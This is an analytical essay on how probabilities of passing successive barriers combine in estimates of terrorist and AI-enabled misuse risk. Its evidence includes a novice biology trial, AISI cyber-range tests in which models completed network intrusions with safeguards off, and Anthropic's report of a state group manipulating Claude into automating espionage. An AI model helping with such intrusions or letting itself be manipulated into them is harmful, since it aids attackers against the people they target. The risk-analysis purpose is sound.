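Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, found a similar contrast in an electric motor control system that sends its signals over three encrypted channels. An attacker who has to search for the keys needs much more effort if each channel has its own. But separate keys give little protection if the attacker knows of a serious flaw in the encryption that the designers don't know about, for example because somebody in the supply chain planted it. An attacker with that knowledge can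 bypass all the keys at once.

### Attackers choose their route

In the actor mix, attackers are drawn at random and all follow the same route. Real attackers have some choice of supplier, method, target and timing. If they choose well, even a correct average over routes and actors will understate their chances of success.

This was one of the main objections that the National Academies committee made to the Homeland Security event tree in 2008. The tree treats attackers' decisions, such as what kind of target to attack, as random events. The committee thought the analysis should produce the probabilities of these decisions rather than take them as inputs. For example, even if a new discovery completely changed the estimated harm from one agent, the tree would still have attackers choose it as often as before. The committee recommended models of intelligent adversaries who observe the defences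 and pursue their own goals.

Five members of the committee made the point more sharply in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine using the tree to assess the attacks of 11 September 2001 beforehand. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. According to the commentary, the attackers picked the best option they could see within their constraints, without assigning probabilities to their choices.

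The analogy is more persuasive for a single path than for the whole tree. The probabilities of the options at each decision add up to one, so a small probability for one target means a larger one for the others. Adding up all the paths therefore restores the probability that seems to be lost by multiplying along one path. The tree can't represent an attacker who takes the best path instead of an average one.

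Suppose, with the same numbers as in the actor mix, that all actors are equally able and that there are ten routes. On one route, each of the four barriers lets an attempt through with probability 0.55, and on the other nine with probability 0.05. Attackers who pick a route at random succeed with probability 0.00916, by the same arithmetic as before. If they all know the easy route, they succeed with probability 0.55^4, or 0.092. That is about ten times as high, and more than 900 times the probability of 0.0001 calculated by assuming independence between barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, averaged across the routes.

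An attacker's choice of route can also raise the probability of success above the Fréchet limit of 0.1. If each barrier let through attempts on the easy route with probability 0.82 and attempts on the others with probability 0.02, the average over routes would still be 10%, but an attacker who knew the easy route would succeed 45% of the time. The limit is still valid for the attempts people actually make, so the analyst's mistake would be to use figures averaged over all routes, including those nobody takes.

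Enders and Sandler argue in *The Political Economy of Terrorism* that terrorists always have this advantage, because they can look for weak spots after governments have decided what to protect. They cite the attempted bombing of a Northwest Airlines flight on 25 December 2009 as evidence that terrorists innovate around fixed security measures. This evidence may not fully apply to a long technical project, though. A passenger can watch how a checkpoint works, but somebody planning a project in secret may not know which supplier is careless or which method is beyond them. Parnell and colleagues allow for this by referring to the constraints that terrorists perceive. The committee, too, described the estimate its recommendation would produce as conservative, meaning on the high side.

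A sensible calculation would therefore treat the average route and the best route as two ends of a range, with the true value depending on the attacker's knowledge. DHS, which is responsible for the tree, promised to adopt all the committee's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. Parnell and colleagues said none of the changes in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's judgement of the method.

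### Effort spent on one barrier is lost to the next

The covariance can also be negative, most simply when the actors are specialists. Suppose that half the attempts come from technicians, who get past execution with probability 0.19 and screening with probability 0.01, and half come from well-connected people, for whom these probabilities are reversed. Each barrier lets through 10% of attempts on average. The chance of getting past both is 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019 for either group, about a fifth of the 0.01 expected under independence.

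Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper bound that doesn't rely on independence within each type. The bound is the smaller of each type's two chances, averaged over the types. Here it is 0.01, so the independent estimate is not too low, however the barriers depend on one another for a particular technician. The bound doesn't help with the mix of capable and ordinary actors, where it equals the Fréchet limit of 0.10. Specialists lose their handicap if they work together, since a group with one of each kind could get past each barrier with probability 0.19 and both with probability 0.036.

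Most actors, specialist or not, have limited money, time and people. Suppose an actor has a 0.8 chance of passing each of two barriers with full effort and a 0.5 chance with half effort (these numbers are again invented). Somebody who studies the barriers one at a time will find 0.8 for each and multiply to get 0.64. But the actor can't devote full effort to both. Splitting it evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and putting all of it into one barrier is better only if the actor can pass the other more than 31% of the time with no effort.

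The two barriers may still be independent for an actor who always splits effort evenly. The product is wrong because each figure of 0.8 assumes full effort on one barrier, and an actor can't put full effort into both. Negative dependence in the strict sense appears when actors divide their effort differently. If half of them favour the first barrier and pass the two with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the other half do the opposite, the average probability of passing each barrier is 0.5, but the probability of passing both is 0.21 instead of 0.25. Both mechanisms make a product of full-effort figures too high, so the difference between them matters little for an estimate.

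Littlewood and Strigini's discussion of the Internet's root servers shows when to expect this effect. At the time there were 13 servers, spread around the world, and the system could work as long as one survived. Physically attacking all of them would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, so an enemy with limited resources could rarely attack several at once, and the distance between servers pushed their failures towards negative correlation. But attackers working over the network could steal the computing power they needed from other people's machines, so their resources were no longer a constraint, and an attack that disabled one server was likely to disable the rest.

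How much a limit on total effort lowers the joint probability depends on whether the attacker can move effort between barriers. Gashi and colleagues model a search for an encryption key in which the chance of success rises in proportion to the number of keys tried. An attacker who can try a fraction f of all possible keys has a chance f of finding one particular key. To find two, the attacker searches for the first and then uses the remaining tries on the second, so the two searches together must take no more than f of a complete search. Each search is equally likely to take any length up to a complete one. If the two lengths are plotted along the sides of a square, the successful combinations form a triangle with two sides of length f, and its area, f²/2, is half the product of the stand-alone chances.

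With four keys the same reasoning gives f^4/24. If every barrier in the running example worked like this, and an actor who put the whole budget into one barrier had a 10% chance of passing it, the joint probability would be about 1 in 240,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. An actor who split the budget evenly and could not move effort between barriers would have an even lower probability, 0.025^4, or about 1 in 2.6 million.

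Few real barriers behave like a key search. Some take so little to attempt that passing them leaves an actor's resources almost intact. Others draw on different resources, such as money for acquisition and patience for execution, and equipment bought for one stage may even help with the next. The risk of counting the same resources twice is clearest with figures from experiments that supply everything except the skill under test. Participants in a laboratory trial don't have to buy the equipment or hide what they are doing, so their success rate describes full effort at one barrier. An analyst who multiplies that rate by a full-effort figure for acquisition assumes that the actor can spend all their resources on both barriers.

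### Secrecy, control and time

Hiding uses resources and interferes with technical work in particular. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied the former American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, the South African one and that of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. She concluded that success depended on how people organized and managed the work as well as on information and expertise, and that secrecy made the work harder to organize and manage because it restricted the spread of knowledge inside a programme. Her later book of the same title describes a direct conflict between the conditions that prevent detection and those in which people produce knowledge.

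An actor who takes every precaution is more likely to stay hidden but less likely to succeed at the task, so passing the detection barrier and passing the execution barrier are negatively dependent. The size of this effect depends on how much tacit knowledge matters, a question on which Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees with Brent and McKelvey. Working in isolation reduces the actor's chance of success only a little if written instructions are enough, but a great deal if people learn mainly from one another.

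The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to overestimate secrecy as a barrier. In her introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Lynn Eden lists secrecy, along with rigid planning, shortages and political interference, among the reasons why staff concentrated on correct procedure and even faked results. She also notes that the Soviet Union still produced biological agents by the ton. A state can tolerate the inefficiency that secrecy causes, but a small group usually can't.

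Groups also have to control their own members. In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) begin by asking why secret organizations keep so much paperwork. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander reprimanded a colleague in writing over a travel claim. In 1986 French police seized papers of the Basque group ETA in a chair factory, which French and Spanish police used in a series of damaging raids. A year later, French police captured an ETA leader carrying a chart of the organization.

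Shapiro and Siegel argue that these groups keep records because members differ in commitment and leaders can't easily see what they do. When an operation fails, a leader can't tell bad luck from laziness without a record of past behaviour. Recruits are scarce, so the leader also needs punishments short of expulsion, and these require a record too. Written records also preserve what leaders know when they die or go to prison. The records improve the group's work, but they also help any police who find them.

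Shapiro and Siegel tested for this trade-off between control and security in 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from 1880 onwards. Substantial conflicts between leaders and members appeared in 57 of them, and 25 mentioned monitoring that reduced the group's security. Memoirs are an unusual sample because they come only from people who survived and wanted to write. Shapiro and Siegel argue that such writers would play down both quarrels and bookkeeping, so the true rates are probably higher. The 25 memoirs are evidence that the trade-off exists, but they don't measure how much it lowers a group's chance of success.

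Shapiro developed the argument into a book, *The terrorist's dilemma*. In his review, Marone (2014) distinguishes two trade-offs, one between security and the efficient use of money and the other between security and control over targets. He also points to a counter-example that Shapiro concedes. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganized itself into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained its members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that such innovations are rare, but Marone questions how Shapiro knows this.

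The exception suggests that the trade-off between security and performance is strongest within one group at one time, when its methods are fixed. Across groups, better organization may improve both, making them positively dependent again. A lone attacker does not face the trade-off because there is nobody to supervise, but doing all the work alone takes longer.

Time connects execution and detection more directly. CISAC's *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2012) explains how the operations researcher Edward Kaplan has modelled terrorist plots as customers waiting in a queue, with undercover agents and informants as the staff who serve them. "Service" begins when an agent detects a plot, and plotters who leave the queue before then carry out their attack. Kaplan used court records to estimate how long plots last, and IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014) reports his result that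 doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80% to 89%.

Those two figures fit a simple model in which detection and completion each have a constant chance of happening in any given week. If detection is four times as likely as completion, the agents have an 80% chance of detecting the plot before it is completed. Doubling the number of agents makes detection eight times as likely as completion, which raises that chance to 89%. Halving the plotters' speed has the same effect as doubling the agents. So a technical task that takes twice as long lowers the chance of escaping detection from 20% to 11%, even if the police do nothing differently.

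Stand-alone estimates of execution usually cover whether somebody could complete the task, not how long it would take. A patient actor who makes repeated attempts is more likely to succeed at execution but also more likely to be detected. Speed also varies between actors. In the same race between completion and detection, plotters who work four times as fast escape detection half the time. If capable people are both more likely to finish and quicker, time strengthens the positive dependence between barriers across actors, even though it produces negative dependence for each actor.

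### When each effect is larger

Differences in capability between actors and limits on each actor's budget can both be present, so an analyst has to compare the sizes of their effects. The mix of capable and ordinary actors multiplied the independent estimate by 92. If each actor also had a single budget, as in the key search, and this made the joint probability for each type 24 times lower, the estimate would be 0.00038, still almost four times the independent figure. If instead the capable tenth passed each barrier with probability 0.28 and the rest with probability 0.08, the average would again be 10%, but the mix alone would raise the estimate only 6.5 times. The same budget limit would then reduce it to about 0.000027, roughly a quarter of the independent figure.

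Positive dependence should therefore dominate when an estimate covers a wide population, from fantasists to trained professionals, and the barriers are strong enough that most people fail. Estimates of how likely anyone at all is to cause serious harm usually meet both conditions. Access to stolen or borrowed resources makes positive dependence more dominant still, because it removes the limit that forces actors to divide their resources among the barriers.

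Negative dependence matters more when the threat model is narrower. If the model specifies one kind of actor with a fixed budget and a deadline, much of the variation in skill is gone, and the main question is how many barriers the budget can cover. Negative dependence also matters more when each barrier is fairly easy by itself. If an actor has an 80% chance of passing each of four barriers, multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives 41%. Positive dependence can at most double that figure, whereas a budget that only just covers one barrier can reduce it to under 2%.

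## One AI system that helps at every barrier

Capable actors have an advantage because of skill and resources that can take years to acquire. An AI system can give people a similar advantage much faster, and the same system may help at every barrier. AI access is then a common cause of several barriers failing, even if the barriers are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one actor in five has AI access and gets past each of the four barriers with probability 0.3. The other four get past each barrier with probability 0.05. The average is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, so anyone who studied the barriers one at a time would find the same 10% as in the running example. But the joint probability is

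0.2 × 0.3^4 + 0.8 × 0.05^4 = 0.001625

or about 1 in 615, which is 16 times the 1 in 10,000 that independence gives. Actors with AI access make a fifth of the attempts and account for 99.7% of the successes.

This factor depends heavily on how many barriers the system helps with. The table uses the same two groups, but AI access changes the probability of passing only some barriers. Everyone passes the others with probability 0.10.

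| Barriers at which AI access helps | Joint probability | Multiple of the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.00055 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.001625 | 16 |

An AI system that helps with only one barrier creates no dependence between barriers, however much it helps. An analyst who knows that a model is very good at one task therefore knows little about how much error comes from assuming independence. That error depends on how general the model's help is, and developers of large language models are trying to make that help general.

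### Why unrelated barriers weaken together

A supplier and a police force deal with the same people. If many of those people gain a capable AI assistant, more attempts get past each barrier, even though neither organization has changed anything.

Suppose a safeguard on a widely used model fails, and the share of actors with AI access rises from one fifth to three fifths. The average pass-through probability rises from 10% to 20% at all four barriers at once, and the joint probability rises from 1 in 615 to about 1 in 206. Investigating any one barrier would miss the cause, which is the failed safeguard.

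The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who favoured three layers of defence: safeguards and access controls on AI models (upstream), checks by supply-chain companies (midstream), and detection and response (downstream). Participants considered model safeguards necessary but insufficient, partly because people can move from one AI tool to another. A background paper for the meeting warned that advances in AI may also make midstream screening less reliable. If so, the same technology weakens two layers that were meant to back each other up.

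The background paper also noted that users can easily get round many safeguards, and that developers can't restrict an open-weight model after its release. Anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its internal parameters. A company that runs its own model can repair a failed safeguard, so the number of actors with AI access may fall again. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or see how people use it. Publishing one such model can therefore raise the pass-through probability of every barrier it helps with, for as long as it remains useful.

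The estimate should account for the model's safeguards by splitting the attempts by AI access, working out each group's chance of getting through the whole chain, and adding the two chances weighted by each group's share of the attempts, as in the first example. Multiplying by the safeguards as a fifth barrier, passed by 20% of actors, would give 1 in 50,000, which is about 81 times too low. Not every attempt has to get past the safeguards, because an attempt can go ahead without AI. The 10% averages also already include the people the safeguards kept out, so the multiplication counts their benefit twice.

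Safeguards can still be very valuable. In that example, halving the share of actors with AI access from 20% to 10% halves the joint probability, the same reduction as halving everyone's probability of passing any one barrier. Denying access to every actor would reduce the joint probability 260-fold. That result assumes that AI makes a sixfold difference at each barrier, for which nobody has good evidence.

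### How uplift compounds

The chain rule applies with or without AI, so the uplift for the whole chain is the product of the uplifts in the conditional pass-through probabilities. If AI doubles the probability at one barrier and changes nothing else, the joint probability doubles. If it doubles all four, the joint probability rises 16-fold (2^4), from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 625 in the running example.

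Modest help at many barriers can therefore have a large combined effect. Raising the chance of success at each of Mueller's twenty barriers from 50% to 60% would multiply his estimate by 38. Walsh's notional uplift of 3.4 over a five-step plan corresponds to an average factor of about 1.28 per step. A developer who tests a model on each step separately and finds no uplift above a factor of 1.3 could wrongly conclude that the model makes little difference to the plan as a whole.

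The combined uplift is limited because no probability can exceed one. If 80% of attempts already pass a barrier, AI can raise that share by a factor of at most 1.25. Even a perfect assistant could raise the probability of passing each 10% barrier in the running example only tenfold. If AI does not affect one of the barriers, the joint probability cannot exceed the probability of passing that barrier, however much AI helps with the other three.

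The uplifts must also describe the same people, but AI can change who reaches each barrier. If it helps weak actors past acquisition, the group that reaches screening is larger but less capable on average. The conditional probability of passing screening may then rise less for the group than for any individual in it, and may even fall.

### When independence overstates uplift

The failed safeguard discussed earlier is one example of this. It doubled the average at every barrier, so the product of the averages rose 16-fold. The true joint probability only tripled, because three times as many people had access and nobody with access became any better. The independent product was too low both before and after the failure, but it was much closer to the true probability afterwards, so it overstated the increase.

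The effect is stronger in the actor mix from the previous section, where skilled actors make a tenth of the attempts and pass each barrier with probability 0.55, while unskilled actors make the rest and pass each barrier with probability 0.05. Suppose AI raises the unskilled actors' probability to 0.3 at every barrier and leaves the skilled actors' probability unchanged.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
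|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass-through probability | 0.10 | 0.325 | 3.25 |
| Product of the averages | 0.0001 | 0.0112 | 112 |
| Joint probability from the actor mix | 0.00916 | 0.0164 | 1.8 |

Multiplying the averages gives a 112-fold uplift, while calculating from the actor mix gives only a 1.8-fold one. AI raises an unskilled actor's chance of passing every barrier 1,296-fold, from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 123. But almost all the successes without AI come from skilled actors, whose chances do not change, and unskilled actors contribute only 44% of the successes even with AI.

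Most of the error is in the baseline. Without AI, the independent product is 92 times too low because it doesn't account for skilled actors' tendency to get past every barrier. With AI, the two groups are more alike, so the barriers are less dependent and the product is only about 1.5 times too low. Dividing the second product by the first therefore overstates the uplift. An analyst who says "AI makes this a hundred times more likely" may have underestimated how likely it was without AI.

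Assuming independence can also understate uplift. If AI instead raises the skilled actors from 0.55 to 0.8 and leaves the unskilled at 0.05, the average pass-through probability rises from 0.10 to 0.125. The product of the averages then rises 2.4-fold, while the true joint probability rises 4.5-fold. The experts at the 2025 meeting similarly distinguished two ways AI could raise biological risk: by spreading capability to more people or by extending what sophisticated actors can do. In these examples, multiplying averages exaggerates the first effect and understates the second.

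A small uplift per attempt does not guarantee a small rise in harm, because AI may also encourage more people to try. Suppose 1,000 attempts would produce about 9 successes without AI and about 16 with it. If AI also triples the number of unskilled attempts, there are 2,800 attempts and about 31 successes. The number of successes nearly doubles from 16 to 31, even though the probability per attempt falls from 0.0164 to 0.0111 because the added attempts are unskilled. A forecast of harm therefore needs both the chance per attempt and the number of attempts.

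### A laboratory trial with novices

Very few experiments measure AI help on several linked tasks and also on the whole sequence. The largest in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 (77 people). The models' safety classifiers, which would have blocked some requests, were off.

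Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of producing a virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). In an analysis they designed after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The table below shows each core task and what multiplication would predict for the sequence. The counts for the last two tasks follow from the differences and ratios the researchers published.

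| | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Completed all three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

The product is too low in both groups, by factors of about 5 and 3. Some of this dependence comes from the design, since participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Even allowing for that rule, if cloning and virus production were independent, about four people across the two groups would be expected to complete everything, but nine did. Counting dropouts as failures at every task also makes the tasks look more dependent, but excluding them raises the prediction only to between four and five.

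Hong and colleagues found that statistical models of the trial predicted the results much better when they included each participant's individual level of skill than when they included only the task and the group. This too is what one would expect from an actor mix. Skill was hard to identify beforehand, though. Prior experience of biology did not predict success at cell culture. A test of non-verbal reasoning did, but participants took it at the end.

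The trial is much less informative about compounding. An uplift of 1.42 at each of three tasks would multiply to 2.9, whereas the observed ratio for the whole sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Although 2.9 is just outside that interval, this is at most weak evidence against compounding, because the 1.42 is itself uncertain and cubing the ends of its interval gives a range of 0.4 to 18. The ratios for the three actual tasks multiply to 1.6, which is well inside the interval for the sequence.

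Four successes against five are too few to settle the question. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the headline result would have been a small benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with such low success rates would detect a true doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that AI was useless for the sequence, let alone that it made people worse.

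The counts do rule out the large effect the researchers had planned for. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, or about 31 people with AI instead of the four who did. Their calculation reached this effect by compounding ratios of only 1.1 to 1.5 at each task. It also allowed for dependence, with a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production. Without that correlation, the same inputs would have given 13% and 31%. The larger mistake was in the rates for individual tasks, since cloning and virus production were far harder for novices than the researchers had thought.

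AI seemed to help people get started. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The exception was the final step of cloning, where the models' answers were often wrong. A model that helps at almost every step may therefore have little effect on how many people complete the sequence if it fails at a step that stops most of them.

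The trial tested only the execution barrier, so it can't show whether AI would also help the same person with acquisition, screening and detection. The researchers also caution that their result isn't a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them continue to improve.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Evidence on whole chains of steps is better in computer security, where testers of AI systems can run the same attack many times at little cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks for these tests. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploration to control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

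In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole chain, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

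A system that completes a chain of 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts must be very reliable at each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones. If the conditional probability of success is the same at every step, it must satisfy

p^32 = 0.6, so p = 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

or about 98.4%. The earlier result of 3 in 10 implies 96.3%. An improvement of about 2% in the success rate at each step is therefore enough to double the rate for the whole chain. With as few as ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, but the arithmetic shows why a small gain in reliability matters so much on a long chain.

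It also shows how hard it would be to estimate the chain's success rate from its individual steps. Measuring each step separately and getting 97.4% instead of 98.4% would give a predicted success rate of 43% for the chain, and getting 99.4% would give 82%. No practical test of single steps is accurate to within a percentage point. Running the whole chain ten times also gives a wide interval, from roughly 31% to 83%, but requires no assumption about how the steps are related.

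The 98.4% figure is an average and may not be the success rate of any actual step. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, the earlier version of the model should have completed about 18 steps on average, and its failed attempts should have stopped after about 12. It actually averaged 22 steps, and its seven failed attempts averaged nearly 18. Perhaps the hard steps came late in the chain, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

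Grouping the steps also changes the figure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into 9 milestones. On that count, 6 successes in 10 imply a 94.5% chance of reaching each milestone from the one before. The success rate for the whole chain is the same under either count, which is a good reason to prefer it as a measure.

The Last Ones simulates only part of a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalised for setting off alerts. Even a weak defence could change the result if it had a chance to detect the model at every step, because those chances compound. If defenders had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the model at each of the 32 steps, the model would go unnoticed 52% of the time, and its success rate would fall from 60% to about 31%.

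### A harder network

AISI then built a more secure network with no deliberate weaknesses. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The jump from constant failure to constant success suggests that uplift on a long chain can arrive suddenly. A model that is unreliable at even a few steps rarely finishes, so the success rate can rise from almost nothing within one generation once models can do those steps reliably.

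Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. They also come from one model on one network, so they are weaker evidence about other networks than twelve tests on twelve networks would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended, and that their goal was narrow. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could probably do more than it had observed.

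No security team responded to the attacks either, so the detection barrier was again largely missing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

The two models' speeds do suggest how help with execution could also weaken detection. Help Net Security gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model is about 2.8 times as fast. In the race between completion and detection described in the previous section, suppose that defenders catch 80% of the slower attacks. An attacker who works 2.8 times as fast would then escape about 41% of the time instead of 20%. These escape rates are calculated, not measured, and defenders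 with AI of their own might also become faster. But one improvement in one system could weaken both barriers, even if the system gets no better at hiding attacks.

### One model across an espionage campaign

Evidence from real attacks is scarcer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected on its systems in mid-September 2025. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated its Claude model into helping. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports about 30 targets. SecureWorld's news article *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, from the first exploration of a target to the preparation of stolen data for removal.

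The case shows that attackers have used a single system at most stages of a real operation, so an analyst has reason to treat AI access as a common cause instead of assigning a separate tool to each stage. It does not show how much the system raised their chances of success. The 80 to 90% figure is the system's share of the work, and a group with state support might have succeeded without AI by using more people. The account also comes from the company whose product the attackers used, which had the best view of the activity and an interest in how the public understood it.

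Relying on one system exposed the attackers to detection. When a group does all its work through a company-hosted model, the company can see many of the stages together, and activity that looks harmless at each stage may look suspicious as a whole. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Hosting can therefore create negative dependence, because using a hosted model improves an attacker's chance at execution but lowers the chance of escaping detection. An actor who runs an open-weight model privately gets the help without that exposure. The Anthropic case doesn't show how often companies catch such activity on the models they host, because campaigns that a company misses don't appear in its reports.

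### Successes that arrive together

The number of successes across many attempts also becomes less predictable when the attempts all rely on one AI system. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts and, as at the start of this section, actors get past each barrier with probability 0.3 if they have AI access and 0.05 if they don't. In one case, each actor independently has a 20% chance of getting access. In the other, access depends on a single safeguard that has a 20% chance of failing for everyone and otherwise holds for everyone.

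| | Separate access | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of at least one success | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of five or more successes | 2.5% | 18% |

Each attempt has a 0.001625 probability of success in both cases, so the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. But with a shared safeguard, successes cluster. There will almost certainly be none if the safeguard holds and about eight if it fails. Real attempts probably fall between the two cases, since people use different models and some can obtain access when others can't.

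Whether clustering increases the expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of incidents. If eight incidents do eight times the harm of one, the expected harm is unchanged. If hospitals, investigators or security teams can handle one incident but not eight at once, the expected harm is greater under the shared safeguard, even though the probability of any incident is four times lower. In that case, an estimate that gives only the probability of at least one success would wrongly make the shared safeguard look safer.

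A long period without a success is also weaker evidence about the risk when the safeguard is shared. With separate access, 1,000 attempts would all fail only 20% of the time, so that result would be some evidence that the estimate was too high. With the shared safeguard, they would all fail 80% of the time. That result would show that the safeguard had held, but it would be almost no evidence of how many attempts would succeed if the safeguard failed.

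Defenders may be able to interrupt a cluster. If the first success reveals the failed safeguard and the developer repairs it quickly, later attempts lose their advantage, which also lowers the expected number of successes. This works best when attempts are spread out over time and somebody can trace the first incident to the model. It does not work for an open-weight model, because copies remain in use afterwards.

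Attempts that use the same AI system can also fail together, because they share its mistakes. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong answers about cloning, and the AI group did slightly worse at that task than the group without AI. If a model consistently gets a necessary step wrong, everyone who trusts it may fail at that step. The model's next version could correct the error for all of them at once.

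## How AI misuse models combine attack steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, released the most detailed public calculation of AI misuse risk, a set of nine models that estimate how much damage certain cyber attacks do each year and how much AI adds to it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give the formulas and a long list of weaknesses, so a reader can see how single steps are combined into a whole attack. They advise against using the precise figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could find where they disagree.

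### Four factors and fourteen tactics

Each model describes one type of actor attacking one type of target in one way. The actor types come from a RAND scale that runs from amateur hackers (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which explains the general method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and attack. They kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

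The expected damage in each scenario is the product of four factors:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Separating the number of attempts from their probability of success lets a model account for AI that increases both. But multiplying the four averages gives the right answer only if the factors don't vary together. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they did not measure the covariance between success and the number of actors, though one might expect more people to attempt an attack that usually works. Suppose AI is equally likely to help a little or a lot. If it helps a little, there are 100 attempts a year and 1% succeed. If it helps a lot, there are 300 and 3% succeed. The expected number of successes is 5 a year, but multiplying the averages, 200 attempts and 2%, gives 4.

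The team splits the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, such as initial access, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and exfiltration (removing data). A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, so each included tactic is a pass-or-fail barrier and the attacker must pass them all.

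These rules remove some of the double counting that affects Mueller's list of twenty. For example, the team sometimes gives defence evasion a 100% chance of success because the figures for other tactics already include an attacker's skill at hiding. In some models, it also gives reconnaissance and preparing tools a 100% chance, because an attacker who fails at those steps never launches the attack, which lowers the number of attempts instead.

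Where AI might help with some techniques more than others, the team splits a tactic further. If an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work, the model uses

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

which assumes that A and B are independent. Positive dependence now has the opposite effect. If each of two ways into a network works half the time, the formula gives a 75% chance of getting in. If both ways fail against the same well-defended targets, the true chance is 50%. Assuming independence therefore makes a chain of necessary steps look too hard and a choice of routes look too easy, and a model with both can be wrong in either direction.

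### Where the estimates come from

The team drew its baseline from incident reports, case studies and statistics, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. One expert then reviewed each model. To test the process, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a bad figure for a single step, but it doesn't show whether the product of all the steps is right.

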